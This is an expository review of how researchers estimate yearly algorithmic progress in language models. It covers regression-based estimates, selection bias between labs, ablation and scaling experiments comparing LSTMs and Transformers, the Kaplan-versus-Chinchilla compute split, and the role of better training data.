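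This result depends heavily on k, which appears in the exponent. For LLaMA and LLaMA 2, k is 0.18 and 0.20, which gives rates of 5 and 4 times a year. For LLaMA 3.1, k is only 0.12 and the rate is 20 times a year. The paper treats this last figure as suspect but does not explain it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a likely reason, which is that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on the same text at every size, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The extra compute went into more parameters but no more data, so it probably improved the larger models less than a balanced increase in both would have. That would make k too low and the rate too high.

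The alternative fits in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show the same difficulty. Fitting a line through all the models, ignoring date, gives a k of 0.22 and a rate of 2.7 times a year. This k is too high, because newer models use better algorithms as well as more compute, so some of the gain attributed to compute comes from the algorithms. Adding the date to the regression gives a rate of 20 times a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. These two ordinary ways of analysing much the same data give rates that differ by a factor of about seven. Using the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the highest score, raises the main estimate from 6 to 9 times a year.

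### A rate from task lengths

Whitfill and colleagues start from a different measure of capability, the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The calculation assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute. In logarithmic terms,

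growth of algorithms = (growth of horizon / γ) − growth of training compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Like k, this comes from models that share a recipe, in this case the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Whitfill and colleagues correct for sizes that had too little training text, and estimate γ at about 0.45. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months then requires effective compute to grow 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly 4-fold, which leaves 3.5 times a year for algorithms. The 95% interval is from 1.9 to 37.

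This estimate covers the later stages of training, including training to reason at length, which Ho and colleagues left out. It also measures something closer to useful work than predicting Wikipedia articles. However, γ comes from only two families, and a modest error in it matters. By the same rough arithmetic, a γ of 0.40 would raise the rate to about 5× a year. The paper's main purpose is to forecast what happens if compute growth slows.

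### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, February 2026) fits a regression to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The performance measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The regression has a term for training compute, one for each of three release periods and one for each major developer. The period terms capture progress that developers share, and the developer terms capture any lasting advantage of a particular company.

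Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by an estimated factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 or 20 months apart, so this is a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the estimated factor is 11, or about 4.4 per year.

These figures exclude improvements that belong to one company, which helps explain why fixed-level comparisons often give higher rates. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that reached a score of 15%, and found that its compute fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher fits lines to the same kind of record-holders.

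The table gives the main statistical estimates, with halving times converted into yearly rates.

| Source | Dataset | Method | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | About 100 image classifiers on ImageNet | Scaling law with date terms | 2.5 (9 months) | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Over 200 language-model evaluations, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with date terms | 2.7 (8.4 months) | 1.8 to 6.3 |
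| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS | Same, updated | Several such laws pooled | About 3 (about 8 months) | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main fit | Scores combined from 38 benchmarks | Effect of compute from LLaMA families | 6 | 1 to 50, across families |
| Same, line through all models | Same | Effect of compute from all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Same, with date in the regression | Same | Ordinary least squares | 20 | 7 to 40 |
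| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons, non-Chinese models | Horizon growth minus compute growth | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 language models on MMLU-Pro | Regression with period and developer terms | About 3.5, shared progress only | Not given |

Most of the central estimates lie between 2.5 and 6 times a year, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the studies overlap in their data and assumptions, and most of the intervals extend well beyond that range. More recent work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), which models automated AI research, takes its rates from this literature and notes that they differ by an order of magnitude.

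### When better labs use more compute, or less

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that gives all models published on the same date the same quality of algorithms. But some companies are well ahead of others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's use compute about 60 times as efficiently and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Such differences would add only noise if they were unrelated to how much compute each company used. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are probably related, because a company decides how much to spend on a training run after seeing how well its algorithms work in smaller experiments.

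An invented example with two labs shows what goes wrong. Each lab's algorithmic efficiency and compute both grow 4-fold a year, and lab A's algorithms are always four times as efficient as lab B's. A model's score counts doublings of effective compute, so doubling real compute adds one point.

| | Compute | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better lab uses more** | | | | |
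| Lab A, year 1 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 6 |
| Lab B, year 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab A, year 2 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Lab B, year 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| **Better lab uses less** | | | | |
| Lab A, year 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Lab B, year 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Lab A, year 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 6 |
| Lab B, year 2 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 8 |

A researcher sees only the compute, the year and the score. When the better lab uses more compute, lab A has 16 times as much as lab B in both years (four doublings) and scores six points higher, so compute appears to be worth 1.5 points per doubling. Between the two years, each lab's compute doubles twice and its score rises by four points. The researcher attributes three of those points to compute and the other to algorithms. At 1.5 points per doubling, one point is worth two thirds of a doubling, so algorithmic progress appears to be 1.6 times a year instead of 4.

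When the better lab uses less compute, the same 16-fold difference in compute goes with only two points, or half a point per doubling. The researcher then attributes one of the four points to compute and three to algorithms. At half a point per doubling, three points equal six doublings, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is 64-fold a year. The equation fits all four models perfectly in both cases, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimated rate is correct.

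Whitfill ran a simulation to see how large the error might be, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. For simplicity, it considers only how efficiently models use data. The true rate of progress in the simulation is 45% a year. The fitted rate is 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of a lab's algorithms and the size of its dataset is 0.5, and 93% when the correlation is −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact figures depend on an assumption about how much the simulated labs differ.

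The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make the published rate too low. But a company with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model without a huge training run, which would make the rate too high. Mertens and colleagues find weak evidence for the second pattern. Developers of larger models seem to use compute less efficiently, but the relationship isn't statistically significant. Their developer terms remove bias from lasting differences between companies, but not from differences between one company's own models. Those differences are also large, with a model at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

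### How much too high?

Whitfill roughly estimates that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate by a factor of nine. The difference comes from β, the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The growth rate of data efficiency is the yearly shrinkage divided by β, so using the larger exponent would cut that rate from 0.90 to about 0.10.

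That is probably too large a correction. Whitfill describes it as a first pass and acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow curves are hard to tell apart. Leaving irreducible loss out of the fit may also contribute to the difference. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent for data is 0.28, but it applies only to the loss above a floor of 1.69. Assuming a very large model, a curve without a floor would need an exponent of just 0.10 to match the formula's fall in loss between one billion and ten billion tokens. Leaving out the floor also reduces the yearly shrinkage in loss by the same proportion, so dividing the shrinkage by the exponent gives nearly the same rate of progress. But if the shrinkage comes from a fit without a floor and the exponent from a fit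 with one, the calculated rate is too low.

Ho and colleagues tried a version with a floor and found similar exponents, but the estimated floor for their main test collection was about zero, so the result provides little evidence for or against this explanation.

Replying to Whitfill in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho concedes that the assumption of equal quality across labs is "clearly false" and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But he still thinks progress is several-fold a year, because different methods and figures from people inside AI companies suggest it. His best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

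The most useful support for this view comes from estimates that measure the effect of compute within a single model family, because every model in the family has the same algorithms and Whitfill's bias can't affect the slope. These estimates give rates of 3.5x and 6x a year, no lower than Ho and colleagues' original figure, which counts against an overstatement as large as ninefold. But the slope comes from only a few families, mostly Meta's. Whitfill recommends running experiments in which researchers choose both the compute and the algorithms, or looking for cases where something unrelated to the quality of a lab's algorithms changed how much compute it could use.

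## Finding which changes produced the gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran the kind of experiments Whitfill recommends, using small language models, to find which changes made between 2012 and 2023 could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They first measured the changes one at a time, then tested how the effects of the largest ones varied as compute grew.

### Reverting one component at a time

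An ablation is an experiment that removes a component of a model, or reverts it to an older version, to see how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They reverted one component, tried several learning rates, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. A Transformer reaches that loss with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is very little compute even for a laboratory experiment.

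| Older version → newer version | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising after each layer → before it | Where the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87 |
| SGD → AdamW | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal → rotary encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| GeLU → SwiGLU | The formula for a unit's output | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm | The formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
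| Older → newer learning-rate schedule | How training steps shrink over time | under 1.05 |

All of the gains are below 2, and some are uncertain. Other teams' estimates for rotary encoding, for example, run from 10% to 70%.

If the gains were independent, multiplying them would give the total gain. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern Transformer at once, producing a model close to the 2017 original. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. Starting from an LSTM instead, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain is 7.9 times. The step from the LSTM to the older Transformer contributes a factor of about six in both the predicted and measured figures, so nearly all of the overestimate comes from the later refinements.

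In an analogy from Gundlach and colleagues, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing old parts one by one in a modern car would therefore give each new part too much credit. Multiplying gains from separate papers overstates the total gain in the same way. It is uncertain exactly how far the measured gains fall short of the product, because they come from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9, but the product is still too high in both cases.

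Some changes are hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from the literature. They used a factor of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better tokenisers and 2 for mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of the network's many sub-networks, or experts, process each token. Multiplying these by the measured gain of 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76 at small scale. The gain they set out to explain, 22,000, is 290 times larger.

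### The LSTM's shallower curve

The ablations would miss a gain that grows with compute. To look for one, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on C4, a collection of web text. They then fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each budget:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The last column of the table follows from α, since halving the left side takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute.

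| Design | A | α | Extra compute needed to halve the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Old-fashioned Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The LSTM's curve is clearly shallower than the other two. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

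The exponents also show how fast the gap widens. An LSTM with compute C_L matches an old-fashioned Transformer with compute C_T when

39.7 / C_L^0.067 = 74.9 / C_T^0.089

Solving for C_L gives a ratio C_L / C_T that grows in proportion to C_T^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or roughly C_T^0.33. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget therefore slightly more than doubles its lead. The same calculation for the two Transformers gives an exponent of only 0.045, so a tenfold increase adds about 11% to the modern version's lead. Neither the later refinements nor the choice of optimiser changes the slope much. When Gundlach and colleagues trained the modern Transformer with SGD, the runs were less stable than with AdamW, but the two curves were nearly parallel.

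An earlier experiment suggests why the slopes differ. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must store what it needs in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can refer back to every earlier token in its window. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared the two designs on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This fits the idea that as models get better, more of their remaining improvement comes from distant context, which LSTMs handle badly.

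### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second change that matters more at large scale is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text. With the same compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that the best model size grows with training compute, C, as C^0.73, and the amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter.

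Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind after training more than 400 models. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

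Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction rather than training models to measure it. They assumed that Chinchilla's loss formula is true and changed only the split between N and D. For their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. By the formula, its loss is 0.53 above the floor, and 0.43 of that comes from the shortage of text. The best split is about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which lowers the loss to 0.43 above the floor. By choosing the best split, a developer could match the first model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

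The gain depends strongly on the budget. These values come from the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from replacing Kaplan's split with Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

The last row is hypothetical, as no sensible developer would follow Kaplan's rule that far. The first row helps explain why the error lasted two years. The two rules give almost the same result at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so following the wrong one would have made little difference until training runs became large.

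Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not adapted to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result, with model size growing as C^0.86 on one of their two datasets, then corrected the set-up step by step. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the decay schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference. Finally, tuning the optimiser separately for each model size brought the exponent to 0.52, close to Chinchilla's 0.50.

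All three errors were worst for small models. The last layer accounts for a large share of a small model's compute, and the warm-up was so long that some small models reached their optimal amount of training before it ended. The errors therefore changed the slope of the fitted line and led to poor recommendations for the largest runs. Similar errors could distort any comparison that relies on slopes measured at small scale, including the one between LSTMs and Transformers.

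### From 76 to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training run. There, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule gives a gain of 352. Correcting the rule gives another 3.7. Changes whose gains they treat as constant give 2.6, which is about what the twofold estimate for mixture of experts and the measured 1.33 for the modern refinements would produce together. The published total is 3,360, while the rounded factors multiply to slightly more:

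352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,390

In an earlier version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues gave the total as 6,930.

Each factor's contribution to a product is hard to determine because it depends on which factor is counted first. Taking logarithms avoids this problem by turning the product into a sum.

| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan-style Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
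| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,390 | 8.13 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The split between them is less meaningful, because one of them corrected a mistake. The models behind the LSTM curve already had plenty of text for their size, and the field made the mistake later, by following Kaplan's rule. If nobody had followed it, the step from the LSTM to a well-trained Transformer would give a factor of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300, and the Transformer would account for the whole 88%.

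A factor of 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1 times a year, and is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Including the literature's estimates for datasets and tokenisers would bring the total to about 16,000, but only if gains multiply cleanly, which the ablations give reason to doubt. Gundlach and colleagues also list small errors in the exponents and many smaller changes they didn't examine as sources of the shortfall. The 22,000 is so uncertain that an exact match would mean little.

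The total applies only to someone with a 2023 compute budget. For a developer who still trains with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give in ten years. Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using the earlier version's curves. If the compute budget grows as it did historically, the gain is 21,400-fold, a halving time of about seven months. If the budget stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, a halving time of about 13 months, and almost all of that gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

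### One series of models, two rates of progress

If a gain grows with compute, the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, all with the same design but each trained with more compute than the last. They assume that, at every scale, mixture of experts doubles efficiency compared with a dense Transformer, in which the whole network processes every token.

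The gain over the dense Transformer is a factor of 2 for every model in the series, so it doesn't grow, while the gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. With the fitted exponents, the modern Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute C as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the lead grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, each year.

| Year | Compute (year 1 = 1) | Gain over a dense Transformer | Gain over an LSTM (year 1 = 1) |
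|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 43 | 2 | 4.3 |

Both columns are correct, but nobody has had a new idea since year 1. A developer in year 4 who mistakes the last column for a record of new ideas will expect next year's ideas to deliver another 63%.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes applies the same reasoning to Ho and colleagues' statistical estimates. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes until 2025, while growing budgets increased the Transformer's lead tenfold. Byrnes argues that Ho and colleagues' method would record this as a tenfold algorithmic improvement after 2018, or about 39% a year.

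If a 2025 Transformer is no better than a 2018 one trained with the same compute, the date terms would show no progress after 2018 in an ideal dataset. But the preferred equation uses the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, and newer models are nearly always larger. If the shared exponent is too small for Transformers, some of their gains from extra compute will look like an effect of the date. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes.

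The 0% in the example is less certain than the 63%, because the advantage of mixture of experts may grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law to more than 300 trained models and finds that the advantage grows as a power of the compute budget. The researchers then used the law to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters that was more than seven times as efficient as its dense equivalent. A commenter under *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT group's post introducing its paper, cites other equal-compute comparisons that suggest a roughly threefold gain when one expert in eight is active and a roughly sixfold gain when one in 32 is. The commenter adds that these models need more text per active parameter than dense ones, so studies that train both kinds on the same amount of text will underestimate the difference.

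By contrast, Hoffmann and colleagues cite an older study, from 2022, in which the benefit of mixture of experts shrank as models grew, though they note that it used a fixed amount of text, which may have hidden some of the benefit. On balance, the newer evidence suggests that a constant factor of 2 is too low for recent models. A factor of 7 would raise the 3,360 to about 11,800. Most of that increase probably doesn't belong in a total for 2012 to 2023, because researchers only later found many of the better ways to scale the number of experts.

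### How far the curves can be trusted

None of the scaling runs used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the total gain is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTM requires an even longer extrapolation. It would need roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with the 2023 budget, so its scaling curve would have to hold up to more than 10 million times the compute of the largest run. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute.

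Over such a distance, the result depends mostly on the difference between the two exponents, 0.093 − 0.067 = 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in each direction, a change of only 0.0065. When they kept the curve fixed at the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed its slope, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the exponent without adjusting A, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times, but the altered curve no longer fits the measurements. The narrower range is therefore more informative, and it corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 2.6 times a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the logarithmic gain throughout. The assumed irreducible loss affects the total much less.

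The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, far smaller than the changes in this test. Poor tuning is a bigger worry. The modern Transformer's exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokeniser and similar text. The Chinchilla formula implies 0.154, but it comes from different text and a different tokeniser. The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 has no comparable check, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale. They point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and that a similar effort might improve the LSTM's curve.

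They did test some obvious alternatives. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the loss of one small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5, so they left it out. But their light tuning could have affected the slope. They chose learning rates by running short trials on networks up to 256 units wide and extending the trend to larger ones. The largest Transformers were 256 units wide, but the LSTMs went up to 384. The four largest LSTMs, which strongly influence the slope, therefore used learning rates that hadn't been tested at that size. If those rates were slightly wrong, the LSTM's curve would look too shallow and the Transformer's gain too large. Training also adjusted the LSTM based on only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made longer patterns harder to learn.

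Other choices favour the LSTM. The passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind on the later parts of longer passages, so the Transformer's lead could be larger at the lengths modern models handle. Comparing the models by FLOP also leaves out training time. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to take them in order, so it makes poorer use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Training an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP would probably take far longer than training a Transformer with the same FLOP.

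The study also stops in 2023. A commenter under Byrnes's post objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the field's more than forty innovations, and lists about fifteen from DeepSeek and Kimi models, including an optimiser called Muon that the commenter credits with a factor of about 2. A reply from the paper's side agrees that such work is important but says it falls outside the study period, since the aim was to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate. That is a fair answer for the 3,360 figure, but the 88% share describes only one decade. Progress since then, much of which has come from training models to reason, may not be as concentrated.

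### Compute-dependent and compute-independent changes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already sorted improvements in a similar way in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call a change compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at small scale but helps a lot with more compute. They estimated most of the gains from figures in the papers that introduced each method.

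| Change | Estimated gain | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token refers back to only some earlier ones) | 4.8–7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory when running a model) | 1 | Dependent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention (faster code for the same calculation) | 1, but 2–4 times faster in practice | Independent |

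The large gains all fall in the dependent class, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, but the evidence for them is mixed. For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues compared translation systems from 2017. An earlier system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times as much as the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ used by the smaller Transformer, for similar quality. The upper figure of 50 comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which takes more compute because it combines the outputs of several trained models. The upper figure for mixture of experts compares the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

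Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the steps the full-size model needs to finish training.

| Change | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
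| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results support the classification only weakly. The combined gain from the "independent" changes falls by almost half when the model roughly doubles in size. If that trend continued, they would provide very little gain at the frontier. The two "dependent" changes improve with size, but only from below 1 to about 1, so the experiment never shows a large gain appearing with scale. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent, because each of these two changes gave a lower final loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The experiments did not test the Transformer or mixture of experts, which account for most of the gains in the first table.

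Henry Josephson, a member of the team, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He wrote that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate", and that compute-dependent changes make up perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

A commenter under a copy of Josephson's article disputes the first part, noting that researchers originally found the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs. The commenter adds that even tiny Transformers are known to do far better than the designs they replaced. Multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, so a test of training loss was unlikely to show its benefit, and engineers could have predicted the memory saving with simple arithmetic.

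Gundlach and colleagues' measurements support the commenter's view of the Transformer. Its lead over the LSTM is already 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, which takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach. The fitted curves, if extended to smaller budgets, meet only at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern graphics chip can perform in about a second. The Transformer helps at any practical scale, and helps more as the budget grows, so it doesn't fit the definition of a change that does little or nothing at small scale.

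Other changes may be harder to spot. The correction to Kaplan's rule gives no improvement at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a researcher who compared the two rules only at that budget would have had no reason to prefer either. But Hoffmann and colleagues found the error using training budgets no larger than about 1/190 of Gopher's. They trained models at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, found the best model size at each, and extrapolated the trend to larger budgets.

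## Separating better data from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed in their scaling experiments, so they couldn't measure the gain from better data. The statistical estimates can't separate data from algorithms either. In Ho and colleagues' equation, D is the number of tokens, so a token of spam counts as much as one from a textbook. If developers switch to better text, their models reach a lower loss with the same N and D, and the improvement appears in the equation as an effect of the date. In the benchmark equation, b includes the gains from both data and algorithms, so a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed could be a factor of 4 from better text and 1.5 from better algorithms, or the reverse.

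The share of algorithmic progress that comes from better data probably depends on the test. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that better data improves performance on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not perplexity. For example, training on worked mathematics problems helps a model on a mathematics exam but does little to improve its predictions of Wikipedia articles. Better data may therefore explain more of the rate of progress measured by benchmarks than of the rate measured by loss.

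### The case that data is most of it

AI researcher and blogger Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. He would model compute, algorithms and data as separate terms, and thinks that data accounts for a large fraction of what forecasters attribute to algorithms.

Beren's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Beren compares this to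 the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

The example doesn't hold compute fixed, since a larger training set also takes more operations to process. It shows that a nearly unchanged architecture can support a large improvement, but not how much of the improvement came from better text. Beren also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, each with revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as he can tell. Those revenues show what developers are willing to pay for data, which is only indirect evidence of how much the data contributes. He describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and says he could be missing something important. He also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more, especially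 through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

Beren's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains how better text could save so much compute. A model first learns the most common patterns in its training text, then progressively rarer ones. In a random sample of the web, celebrity gossip and forum slang are much more common than advanced mathematics, so only a large model with a long training run learns much of the mathematics. If the developer fills the training text with mathematics instead, a small model can learn it early. By this account, the developer has only changed what the small model learns first, without making it a better learner in general.

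Epoch AI also thinks most of this progress might come from better data. To settle the question, Beren proposed taking a training recipe from 2022 and one from 2025, and using each to train one model on 2022 data and another on 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented model recipe and a public text collection. A recipe includes the network design, optimiser, starting parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

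The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models using OLMES, a combined score from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing loss on one collection would have favored models trained on similar text. Such scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

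A multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves of score against compute. Suppose the score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and newer text raises it by 5.4 points at every budget. The older text then needs 10^(5.4/5), or about 12, times as much compute to reach the same score. Equivalently, the newer text needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the older text's score at 10¹⁹. This comparison stays within the budgets Patel and Han used, whereas matching the newer text's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP would require extending the older text's curve to 1.2 × 10²⁰. In this example, noise that shifts the score by one point changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6.

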